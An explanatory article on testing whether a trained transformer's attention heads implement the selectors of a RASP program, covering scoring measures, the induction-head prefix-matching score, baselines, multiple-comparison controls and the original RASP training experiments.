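# Comparing a trained transformer's attention patterns with the selectors of a RASP program

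## What is a RASP selector, and what in a transformer corresponds to it?

A transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models, processes all the symbols of a sequence in parallel. RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced it as a way to describe, in a few readable lines, a computation that a transformer can carry out. The central object in most RASP programs is the selector, which specifies the positions from which each position in the sequence takes information. A selector corresponds to a transformer's attention pattern, which has the same shape and which anyone with access to the model can record while it runs.

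A researcher who suspects that a trained model reverses strings by a particular procedure can test this by writing the procedure in RASP, working out its selectors, and comparing them with the model's attention patterns. This kind of test is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a trained network's procedure from its weights and activations.

### The parts of a transformer

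The input is a list of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, single characters. Each token has a position, numbered here from 0. The model first looks up a vector for each token and, in many designs, adds a second vector that encodes the position. From then on every position has one running vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. Both parts read the running vectors and add their results back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts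 each position's vector into scores for the possible output tokens.

Only attention moves information from one position to another. The MLP applies the same function to each position separately. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream independently.

One head works as follows. Let $x_i$ be the running vector at position $i$, written as a row.

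1. **Logits.** The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query and each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query $i$ and key $j$, divided by the square root of their dimension $d_k$, is the attention logit $\ell_{ij}$. Since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only ever act together, they fold into one query-key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T/\sqrt{d_k}$, and then $\ell_{ij} = x_i W_{QK} x_j^T$.
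2. **Softmax.** The head turns each row of logits into positive weights that add up to 1: $A_{ij} = e^{\ell_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{\ell_{im}}$. The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Its rows are the query positions, which receive information, and its columns are the key positions, which supply it.
3. **Weighted sum.** A third matrix turns each running vector into a value, $v_j = x_j W_V$, and the head averages the values with the weights in row $i$.
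4. **Output.** A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at position $i$.

Steps 3 and 4 also combine into a value-output matrix $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, so the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ at position $i$. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two-matrix form for its compiler, which turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

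GPT-type models also have a causal mask, which lets position $i$ read only from positions up to and including $i$. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP for transformer encoders, which have no such mask.

### The operations of RASP

A RASP program takes in a sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. It starts with three built-in sequences: `tokens`, the input itself; `indices`, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on; and `length`, which repeats the length of the input at every position. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

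Elementwise operations combine sequences position by position, so no information moves between positions. For example, on the input "hi", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2].

A RASP program needs `select` and `aggregate` to combine information from different positions. The `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition on pairs, and returns a square matrix of true and false entries. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the condition "key is less than query", the row for query 1 is true only at key 0, the row for query 2 is true at keys 0 and 1, and the row for query 3 is true everywhere. The `aggregate` operation takes such a matrix and a sequence of values, and for each row it averages the values in the true columns. With the matrix above and the values [10, 20, 30], it returns [10, 15, 20].

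Strictly speaking, a selector is a function that produces such a matrix for each input, so the same selector gives a 3 by 3 matrix on a three-letter string and a 5 by 5 matrix on a five-letter one. A single line of code therefore gives a testable prediction of where a head should attend on every input of every length.

When a selector row has exactly one true entry, `aggregate` returns the value at that position without averaging, so a RASP program can move letters as well as numbers. When a row has no true entries, `aggregate` returns a default value such as 0. Softmax attention has no equivalent of an empty row, because the weights in each row always add up to 1.

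The remaining operation is `selector_width`, which returns the number of true entries in each row. If the selector picks all positions with the same token as the current one, its width on "hello" is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs. Weiss and colleagues build `selector_width` from `select` and `aggregate`, and the construction takes less computation when the input begins with a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token.

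### Reversing "hey"

The program for reversing a string is short:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", the keys are the indices [0, 1, 2]. The length is 3 at every position, so the queries are 3 − 0 − 1, 3 − 1 − 1 and 3 − 2 − 1, or [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0.

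| Query position | Key 0, "h" | Key 1, "e" | Key 2, "y" | Target weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "h" | F | F | **T** | 0, 0, 1 | y |
| 1, "e" | F | **T** | F | 0, 1, 0 | e |
| 2, "y" | **T** | F | F | 1, 0, 0 | h |

Read downwards, the last column is "yeh". The column before it is the target pattern, the form of the selector that one can lay beside an attention pattern. To get it, write the selector as a matrix $M$ of ones and zeros and divide each row by its sum:

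$$T_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_m M_{im}}$$

The division doesn't change the `flip` selector, because each row has a single 1. In the same-token selector on "hello", the row for each l has two 1s, which the division turns into a weight of 1/2 on each l.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula and shows how an attention head can implement it. If the logits are the entries of $M$, softmax gives the target pattern at zero temperature. Multiplying $M$ by a large number $\beta$ before the softmax approximates this. In a row with one selected position out of three, the selected position gets weight $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 2)$, which is about 0.58 for $\beta = 1$ and about 0.99 for $\beta = 5$. The weight approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows but never reaches it. In a row with nothing selected, all the logits are equal, so softmax spreads its weight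 evenly over the whole input, while the formula for $T$ would divide by zero. Such a row has no target pattern unless the program or the model supplies a position to receive the weight, such as a BOS token.

A comparison can go wrong unnoticed if the selector matrix and the attention pattern have different orientations. In the worked matrices of Weiss and colleagues, the rows are queries and the columns are keys, but the general formula in their overview swaps the two indices. The worked matrices match the usual layout of attention patterns and the layout used by Zhou and colleagues. Transposing the target by mistake would have no visible effect on `flip`, whose matrix is its own transpose, but with the "less than" selector above it would have every position reading from the wrong side.

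The causal mask in a GPT-type model also rules out this example, because position 0 of "hey" has to read from position 2. For such models, Zhou and colleagues use a causal version of RASP in which a selector can be true only at the query position and earlier positions, and they take the last element of the program's output as the prediction of the next token. A program for reversal would then run over the prompt and whatever part of the answer the model has already produced, and its selectors would differ from `flip`.

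### Which part matches which

| In RASP | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| A sequence of values | Part of the residual stream, across all positions |
| Elementwise operation | MLP |
| Selector | Attention pattern of one head |
| `select` and `aggregate` together | The whole head, including the values it moves |

Lindner and colleagues say only that one side of each of these pairs "roughly corresponds" to the other, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) also presents its version of the table as rough functional correspondences. The match is loose partly because a RASP selector's entries are true or false and RASP's averages are uniform, while softmax gives some weight to every unmasked position and can weight the selected ones unequally. Weiss and colleagues have in mind a head whose logits are strongly negative for unselected position pairs,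 and higher and similar to one another for selected ones.

Other dialects of RASP define selectors differently. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) uses a version in which a selector holds real-valued scores and the aggregate applies the softmax. A selector in that dialect is a contribution to the attention logits, so its entries can be compared with attention weights only after the softmax has been applied. Only true/false selectors have a target pattern in the sense used above.

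We can also predict the size of a transformer that could run a RASP program by using two rules to assign the program's operations to layers. Each aggregate becomes an attention head in a layer later than everything it depends on, and each elementwise operation goes in the earliest layer where its inputs are available.

Under these rules, `reverse` needs an attention head that its two lines of code don't show, because RASP has to compute `length`. RASP can only average, so it marks position 0 with a 1 and all other positions with a 0, averages over the whole input and takes the reciprocal. On "hey" the marks are [1, 0, 0], the average is 1/3 at every position, and the reciprocal is 3. This takes one head in the first layer, with a weight of 1/3 everywhere. The first layer's MLP can then compute `length - indices - 1`. The `flip` selector uses the result as its queries, so its head must be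 in the second layer. A transformer that follows the program should therefore have two layers with one head each. The first head's attention pattern should be uniform, and the second's should run along the diagonal from top right to bottom left.

Weiss and colleagues treat such counts as upper bounds on what a task needs, because somebody may find a shorter program, and aggregates in the same layer that use the same selector can share a head. The counts also depend on conventions. Sasha Rush's Python tutorial, which has the same title as their paper, *Thinking Like Transformers*, implements a variant whose aggregate sums values instead of averaging them. `length` then needs no reciprocal, but according to the tutorial, its layer counts may be too low by a factor of two for a transformer that averages. Tracr's counts can be too high, because its layers always begin with attention. If a program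 first compares each token with "x" and then averages the results, the first attention layer does nothing and the head that computes the average is in layer two, although one layer would be enough under the original placement rules. The order of the heads is therefore a better guide than the layer numbers when looking for a predicted pattern in a trained model.

### Three claims in one sentence

The correspondence holds by construction in a model compiled by Tracr, but it is a hypothesis in a model that has learned from examples. Huang and colleagues point out that proofs that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations do not show that trained ones do so in a form people can read. Zhou and colleagues use RASP to predict which tasks a transformer will learn to solve on inputs longer than its training inputs, but they are careful not to claim that the learned weights will be close to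 the compiled ones.

So suppose that somebody trains a two-layer model to reverse strings, finds the reversed diagonal in a second-layer head, and announces that the head implements `aggregate(flip, tokens)`. That sentence contains three claims:

- The head reads from the opposite end of the string.
- What it moves from there is the identity of the token.
- Later computation uses what it has moved, so that the model's answer depends on it.

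The attention pattern is direct evidence only about where the head reads. In RASP, several aggregates can use the same selector. On "hey", `aggregate(flip, tokens)` gives "yeh" and `aggregate(flip, indices)` gives [2, 1, 0]. Both programs use the selector `flip` and so have the same target pattern, which means that even exact measurements of attention weights couldn't tell them apart.

An attention head has the same split. Elhage and colleagues describe which positions a head moves information from as "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes it. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines the first and the value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ the second, so Tracr compiles a selector into $W_{QK}$ and its aggregate into $W_{OV}$. In a trained model, the residual stream at position 2 of "hey" may hold the letter, its index, the length of the string and whatever else earlier components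 have written there, and $W_{OV}$ determines which of these the head moves. If $W_{OV}$ is zero, the head contributes nothing, even if its attention pattern matches the selector perfectly.

Even when the head moves the right letter, later layers may not use it. They read the residual stream through their own matrices, which may not pick up the directions in which this head writes. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase what other components have written. Another head may also supply the same letter, in which case the answer could stay the same if this head were removed.

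The attention pattern is still useful, because a mismatch with a program's selector can immediately count against that program if the comparison is fair.

 

Sun and Toneva (2026) make the general point in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be running it.

Attention patterns can also give indirect evidence that a later layer uses earlier results. In the reversal model, the second-layer head needs information about the string's length to attend to the opposite end of the string, and in a model with one head per layer, only the first-layer head can have supplied it. If the reversed diagonal appears on strings of many different lengths, the second layer must be using something that the first-layer head moved. This doesn't show that the first-layer head averaged uniformly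 over the string, as the RASP program does, because it could have copied the index of the last position instead, which works just as well.

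## How is an attention pattern scored against a predicted selector?

To score a selector against a head, you need a trained model, a RASP program and a set of inputs. For the two-layer reversal model, the score measures how much of the second-layer head's attention falls on the reversed diagonal that `flip` predicts, averaged over many strings. The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the program on a few hundred inputs and store the matrix that each selector produces on each of them. The inputs should differ in length as well as content. If every string has ten letters, the mirrored position is always 9 minus the current index, and a head can find it without any information about the length.
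2. If the model has a causal mask, set every entry to the right of the diagonal to false. If this removes entries that the program needs, as it does with `flip`, the comparison has to wait for a causal version of the program.
3. Divide the rows to get the target patterns, but only after the masking. In the same-token selector on "hello", the first l selects both l's, but under a causal mask it can read only itself, so its target weight is 1. Dividing first would leave a weight of 1/2, and no attention row adds up to 1/2.
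4. List the heads in the layers that the program allows. In the reversal model, that means the second layer for `flip` and the first for `length`.
5. Record the attention patterns of these heads on the same inputs and score each head against the target. If the model adds a BOS token, the attention pattern has one more row and column than the selector, and a target that is off by one position can give a perfect head a score of zero.
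6. Take the best head and score it again on fresh inputs that played no part in the choice. This second score is the one to report.

### Five measures on one row

Suppose the target row for position 0 of "hey" is (0, 0, 1) and the head's learned weights are (0.05, 0.15, 0.80). Let $T_j$ be the target weights, $A_j$ the learned weights, $R_j = (A_j + T_j)/2$ their average, and $n$ the number of positions.

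| Measure | Formula for one row | Value here | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the selected set | $\sum_{j\ \text{selected}} A_j$ | 0.80 | 1 |
| Total variation distance (TV) | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lvert A_j - T_j\rvert$ | 0.20 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j T_j \log_2\frac{T_j}{R_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j A_j \log_2\frac{A_j}{R_j}$ | 0.11 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (A_j - T_j)^2$ | 0.02 | 0 |
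| Intersection-over-union (IoU) | $\sum_j \min(A_j, T_j) \,/ \sum_j \max(A_j, T_j)$ | 0.67 | 1 |

The weight on the selected set is the easiest measure to interpret. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes where the program predicts. But it doesn't depend on how the head divides that weight when the selector picks several positions. For the unmasked same-token selector on "hello", the target when the query is either l is 1/2 on each l, but a head that puts all its attention on the first l still has a selected weight of 1. For a selector that picks every position, like the one used to compute `length`, the measure is useless because every attention pattern has a selected weight of 1.

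TV is the amount of weight that would have to move to turn one row into the other. When the selector picks a single position, TV is 1 minus the weight the head puts on that position. When it picks several, TV also depends on how evenly the head divides its weight among them, so the head that puts all its weight on the first l gets a TV of 0.5.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the learned row and the target row with their average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the learned row from the target would be infinite here, because it divides by the target weight, and softmax puts some weight where the target has none. With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays between 0 and 1. It penalizes weight placed outside the target positions more than uneven weight among them. Against a target of (0.5, 0.5, 0), the learned rows (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) both have a total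 variation distance of 0.20, but their Jensen-Shannon divergences are about 0.03 and 0.11.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, use IoU to rank Python programs as descriptions of attention heads. For attention rows it carries the same information as TV. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and the larger is half their sum plus half their difference. Both rows add up to 1, so summing over the row gives $\sum_j \min(A_j, T_j) = 1 - \text{TV}$ and $\sum_j \max(A_j, T_j) = 1 + \text{TV}$, and therefore

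$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1 - \text{TV}}{1 + \text{TV}}$$

With a TV of 0.20, the IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. IoU makes a match look worse than TV does. A pattern with an IoU of 0.60 has only a quarter of its weight in the wrong place. The formula also holds for a whole matrix if TV is averaged over its rows, but averaging the IoUs of the rows usually gives a higher number. With one perfect row and one completely wrong row, the IoU of the matrix is 1/3 and the average of the row IoUs is 1/2.

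Mean squared error can be misleadingly small for long strings because it divides by the number of positions. If the selector picks one position out of 100 and the head puts all its weight on a different one, the head makes two errors of size 1, so its mean squared error is 2/100, or 0.02. The three-letter row above has the same score, although 80% of its weight was in the right place. The error can be even smaller when the selector picks many positions. If the target is uniform over 50 of 100 positions and the head attends uniformly to the other 50, the error is only 0.0004. When Weiss and colleagues trained some transformers to imitate their programs' selectors, they added the squared error to the training loss and had to multiply it by 100 first because it was so small.

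For reporting a match, TV and the selected weight together are enough in most cases.

### Inputs on which rival selectors differ

A high score supports a selector only over rivals that predict a different pattern on the same inputs. For example, a head might attend to the mirrored position or to the same token elsewhere. On "abba", both rules select the same four cells of the matrix, because each letter's mirrored position holds its only other occurrence, so none of the five measures can distinguish the rules. On "abcd", the mirrored-position rule selects those four cells again, but the same-token rule selects nothing because no letter repeats.

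The string "abab" is a better test than "abcd" because both rules make a prediction in every row and never agree. For the first a, one rule selects the mirrored position, 3, which holds a b, and the other selects the second a, at position 2. The total variation (TV) distance between the two target patterns is 1 in every row.

Before recording any attention, one can therefore score the rivals' target patterns against each other on the planned inputs, which requires no model. If their average TV is only 0.05, any head's average TVs against the two rules can differ by at most 0.05, so the experiment cannot distinguish the rules.

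Shuffling the tokens helps distinguish a positional rule from one based on token identity. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls a head positional if its attention stays in place when the input tokens are reordered, and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens. For example, swapping the last two letters of "abba" gives "abab". A mirrored-position head should still attend to the same positions, while a same-token head should follow the letters. Shuffling cannot distinguish two positional rules that select the same positions, such as the mirrored position and "9 minus the current index" on ten-letter strings. Telling those two apart requires strings of other lengths.

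### Rows where nothing is selected

On "abcd", every row of the same-token selector is empty, so no row has a target pattern. The head's attention weights still sum to 1 in each row, so scoring code that leaves the empty target rows as zeros lowers every head's score. If half the rows are empty, a head that matches all the others perfectly gets an IoU of 0.5. Filling the empty rows with uniform weights is no better, because it penalises a head that puts its attention on the BOS token in those rows.

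One sound option is to leave out the empty rows and report how many there were. The other is to add a rule to the program, for example that a position with nothing to select reads from the BOS token. The empty rows then test a prediction that can fail, but a single score combines the results for both rules. If nine rows in ten are empty, a head that always attends to the BOS token gets an average selected weight of 0.9 without ever following the same-token rule. The two kinds of row therefore need separate scores.

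Under a causal mask, every head also scores perfectly on the row for position 0, because that position can attend only to itself and its weight there is always 1. This raises the average noticeably on short strings, so it is best to drop the row.

### An established template: the prefix-matching score

Researchers who study language models often score heads against fixed templates without writing a RASP program. The best-known template is for the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that came after it last time and makes the model more likely to output that token next. The attention part of this definition is a selector:

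```
prev   = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
induct = select(prev, tokens, ==)
```

The first line fetches the preceding token for each position. The second selects the positions whose preceding token equals the current token. On "xyzxyz" with a causal mask, the second x selects the first y.

The prefix-matching score is a head's average weight on this selected set. Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common, repeat them four times after a start-of-sequence token, and average over ten such examples. In the third and fourth copies, each token has two or three selected positions. The score must add up the weights on these positions, because one of the heads they test scores 0.94 and a plain average over the individual matrix entries could hardly exceed 0.5.

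Later versions mostly use two copies, which leaves a single selected position per row. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives the formula for a sequence with a BOS token at position 0, $N$ random tokens, and the same $N$ tokens again:

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

The token at position $t$ in the second copy first occurred at $t - N$, so the token that followed it then is at $t - N + 1$. The sum excludes the first copy, where the selector's rows are almost all empty because few of the random tokens have occurred before.

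The test sequences use random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, whether or not they followed the current token before. Olsson and colleagues point out that such a head could be mistaken for an induction head. They also found that without the start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got anomalously low scores on the test sequences.

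The score is still in regular use, but its settings vary between papers. The speech-recognition paper and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) both repeat 50 random tokens, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) repeats 100, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats 1,000. The number of tokens affects what a score means, since a head with uniform attention would score about 1/75 with 50 tokens and about 1/1,400 with 1,000.

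The scores also depend on the kind of token. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computed them for SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture. The scores had a similar distribution over the heads for all three inputs, but their strength varied. A high score on random tokens doesn't mean that the pattern is common elsewhere. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) attributes under two percent of the attention weight on prose to the token matching that a classic induction head performs.

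Opinions differ on whether the attention score is enough to identify an induction head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses only this score, on the grounds that high scores specifically indicate induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also measures how much the head's output favours the right token. This is closer to the original definition, which requires both. A head can score high on one measure and low on the other. Olsson and colleagues examined a head involved in translation that has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

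### Baselines and thresholds

Whether 0.3 is a high score depends on what a head can score without following the selector. For `flip` on a string of $n$ letters, uniform attention has a selected weight of $1/n$ and an IoU of $1/(2n-1)$, which is 0.2 for "hey" and 0.005 for 100 letters. A head that always attends to the first token matches the selector in one row per string, and a previous-token head in one row at most. These baselines are low because `flip` is an unusual pattern. They are much higher for selectors that mostly pick nearby positions or the start of the sequence, where many heads in language models already put their weight. Hayes and colleagues add two random baselines. One puts all of each row's weight on a random position, and the other puts every row's weight on the same random position.

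A head that prefers certain distances can also appear to follow a rule about content. If it favours recent tokens and the selected token is usually recent, it will score well whatever the token is. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* corrects for this by dividing the attention on a key by the head's average attention at the same distance, after excluding positions that receive attention by default. A value of 1 means the head has no preference for the key beyond the effect of distance. The same correction would work for a RASP selector that compares tokens, but not for a purely positional one like `flip`.

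Many works turn the scores into a yes or no, and the cut-offs are not equivalent:

- **A fixed weight.** In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, and some reach 0.98.
- **A multiple of the uniform baseline.** *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) scores heads on six templates, including previous-token, first-token and induction, and assigns a head to a class if its attention to the target is at least 30 times $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets. With one target, that requires a weight of about 0.30 in a context of 100 tokens but only 0.03 in a context of 1,000. The ratio also cannot exceed $T-k$, so the values of a million and more that the paper reports for previous-token heads must come from some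 other denominator.
- **A percentile.** *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile in both prefix matching and copying, and finds seven among 1,024. A percentile always lets some heads through, even in an untrained model. Here about 51 heads pass each test by definition, and if the two scores were unrelated, two or three would pass both.

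The scores may have no natural cut-off. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found three duplicate-token heads with much larger scores than the rest, but the scores of previous-token and induction heads fell off gradually. Publishing the scores of all the heads is more informative than listing only those that passed.

### The best of many heads and programs

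The procedure includes the sixth step because the best of many scores is too high on average. Suppose an unrelated head has a 1% chance of passing some threshold. If GPT-2-small's 144 heads were independent, there would be a 76% chance that at least one passed. With ten candidate programs, about 14 of the 1,440 comparisons would pass by luck.

Searching through programs can raise scores substantially. For TinyLlama-1.1B, Hayes and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.28 when they compare each head with the program written for it, and 0.67 when they use the best program from the whole library. Some of that gain may be real, since a program written for one head can describe another head better than that head's own program does, but we can't tell how much from the maximum score alone.

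Fresh inputs remove the part of the score that comes from chance variation between inputs, but they don't help when the selector and the head's real rule coincide on the whole distribution. If every string in both sets is a palindrome like "abba", a same-token head will pass as a mirrored-position head as easily on the fresh set as on the original set.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a different control, which is to repeat the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis, run without correcting for the number of comparisons, found brain activity related to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some internal activations correlate significantly (at the 5% level) with whether a film review is positive.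 Applying the control to selectors means searching through all the same heads and programs in the untrained network and comparing its best score with the trained network's.

This control may be too easy for attention patterns to beat. The attention logits of a freshly initialised transformer are usually small, so its attention is close to uniform and the control adds little to the uniform baseline. The paper also lists stricter controls, such as the trained network with one block re-initialised or a partly trained checkpoint. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) gives scores for partly trained checkpoints of a small model with nine heads per layer. At training step 120, before the loss dropped, all the heads had negligible previous-token and induction scores. By step 200, the first layer's heads had high previous-token scores and the second layer's had high induction scores, and plots of the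 average attention patterns showed the weight on the predicted diagonals.

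## Did the first transformers trained on RASP tasks learn the programs' selectors?

The transformers mostly didn't learn the selectors. When Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, they trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written programs, and compared the models' attention patterns with the programs' selectors. The models solved almost all the tasks nearly perfectly, but their attention matched the selectors on one task (counting letters in a string with a BOS token) and partly matched them on another (reversing a string).

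The comparison was a side result of experiments that mainly tested whether the size of a RASP program predicts how large a transformer the task needs.

### Eight tasks, four models each

In the examples below, § is the BOS token.

- **Reverse** turns "abc" into "cba".
- **Histogram** gives the number of times each token occurs, so "aba" becomes [2, 1, 2]. Weiss and colleagues trained models on versions with and without a BOS token.
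- **Double histogram** gives, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often. "§abbc" becomes [§, 2, 1, 1, 2], because a and c both occur once.
- **Sort** turns "§cba" into "§abc".
- **Most frequent** lists the different tokens from most to least frequent and fills the remaining positions with §, so "§abbccddd" becomes "§dbca§§§§".
- **Dyck-1 and Dyck-2** label every prefix of a string of brackets as balanced (T), not yet balanced (P) or beyond repair (F). "()())" becomes "PTPTF". Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-2 has two.

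Weiss and colleagues worked out the number of layers and heads from each program and trained models of that size. If a program needed more heads in some layers than in others, they gave every layer the largest number. The models were encoders without a causal mask, so the selectors apply to them unchanged.

Each model trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 sequences of length 0 to 100, with another 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. For most tasks, the tokens were drawn uniformly at random from an alphabet of 100 for reverse and sort and 26 for the counting tasks. The bracket strings were biased towards legal prefixes, because otherwise most labels would be F. Each task had four models, trained with two learning rates and two decay rates, and their only training signal was the correct output.

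| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Best accuracy of four | Attention matches the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99% | Partly |
| Histogram with BOS | 1, 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Histogram without BOS | 1, 2 | 99.97% | No |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58% | No |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96% | No |
| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 95.99% | No |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.67% | No |
| Dyck-2 | 3, 1 | 99.85% | No |

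Accuracy here is the share of output tokens that are correct, so a model with 95.99% accuracy gets about two tokens wrong in a string of 50. The Dyck-2 program uses an operation that ordinary RASP lacks, `select_best`, which keeps only the highest-scoring selected position in each row.

The last column records what Weiss and colleagues saw in attention heatmaps. They give no score, such as total variation distance, and no threshold for a match. They also don't say how many inputs they looked at or whether the four models for a task showed the same pattern. A "no" could therefore mean anything from a loose resemblance to a completely different pattern. Four models are also too few to tell how often training produces a given pattern, especially as they differed in learning-rate settings.

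### The match on histograms

The histogram program with a BOS token needs a single head:

```
same_or_0 = select(tokens, tokens, ==) or select(indices, 0, ==)
share     = aggregate(same_or_0, indicator(indices == 0))
hist      = 1/share - 1
```

Every position selects all copies of its own token and the BOS token at position 0. The rest works like the computation of `length`, with `indicator` putting a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else. On "§hello", each l selects three positions, so the average of `indicator` over them is 1/3. The reciprocal is 3, and subtracting 1 for the BOS token gives the correct count, 2.

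Weiss and colleagues show the trained head's attention on "§aabbaabb" next to the program's pattern, and the two look very similar. That string is a limited test because both letters occur four times. Their slides for a talk on the paper show the same comparison on a ten-token sequence with letters that occur once, twice and three times.

This match is the most informative in the experiment because the model could have solved the task in at least one other way. The trained head attended to matching tokens, but a head with uniform attention could have collected the frequencies of all 26 letters at every position, and the MLP could then, in principle, have picked out the right one.

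But in a heatmap, it is much easier to see which cells are bright than how the weight is divided among them. Suppose a head gives the BOS token twice the weight of each matching letter. For an l in "§hello", the weights are then 1/2 on the BOS token and 1/4 on each l, instead of the 1/3 on all three that the program implies. The total variation distance is 1/6, and the same cells are bright. The MLP can still count the letters, because a letter that occurs $k$ times gives the BOS token a weight of $2/(2+k)$, which determines $k$. So the visual match supports the claim that the head selects these positions, but it is little evidence that the head averages over them as `aggregate` does.

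Weiss and colleagues also didn't intervene on the model, for example by replacing the learned pattern with the program's. This omission matters less than usual for one of the three claims, that the output depends on the head. The model has only one head, and without it no position could have information about the rest of the string.

### Reverse: one head of two

The program for reversing a string predicts uniform attention in the first layer, to compute `length`, and attention along the reversed diagonal, the selector `flip`, in the second. On the input "abcde", the trained model's second-layer head appeared to Weiss and colleagues to match `flip` perfectly. The first-layer head put extra weight on the last position instead of attending uniformly. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (Zavoral, Variš and Bojar, 2024) also describes the match on this task as only partial.

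The second-layer match is not very surprising, given the model's 99.99% accuracy on strings of up to 100 letters. Because the letters are random, the correct output at each position depends only on the letter at the mirrored position, and only attention can move that letter across. Models with a single layer fail at this task, as the next experiment shows, so the second-layer head has to do it.

Many attention patterns, however, carry information about the length. Copying the index of the last position works as well as averaging over the whole string. This would explain the extra weight on that position, but Weiss and colleagues didn't test whether the head copies this index.

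A RASP selector couldn't produce this pattern in the first layer. A selector's condition applies to one pair of positions at a time, and whether position 4 is the last one depends on whether there is a position 5. The usual RASP expression for the last position is `select(indices, length - 1, ==)`, which requires the length to be computed first. An attention head can find the last position without the length, because softmax divides the weight among all the positions in a row according to their logits. If the logit of key $j$ is $\beta j$, the last position of a long string gets a weight of about $1 - e^{-\beta}$, which is 0.63 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.95 for $\beta = 3$. `select_best` would add the same ability to RASP, and Weiss and colleagues describe it as reflecting the power that softmax gives to attention.

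The slides also show how easily a comparison by eye can miss this difference. They label the first layer of a two-layer reversal model `full_s`, the name of the uniform selector, above its attention patterns, although the paper reports that its model's first-layer head was not uniform. The slides may show a different training run.

### Selectors that no softmax head could match

We can't learn much about the models from some of the mismatches. The histogram program without a BOS token uses two selectors. The first is the same as in the version with BOS, except that position 0 holds an ordinary letter. The second selects position 0 only if it holds the same letter as the current position, so that the program can correct its count.

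With 26 equally likely letters, the letter at a later position differs from the first one about 96% of the time. In those rows the second selector picks nothing, and no softmax head can reproduce an empty row. A model might make the same correction by attending to some other position whenever the letters differ, but its heatmap would still look wrong compared with the program's.

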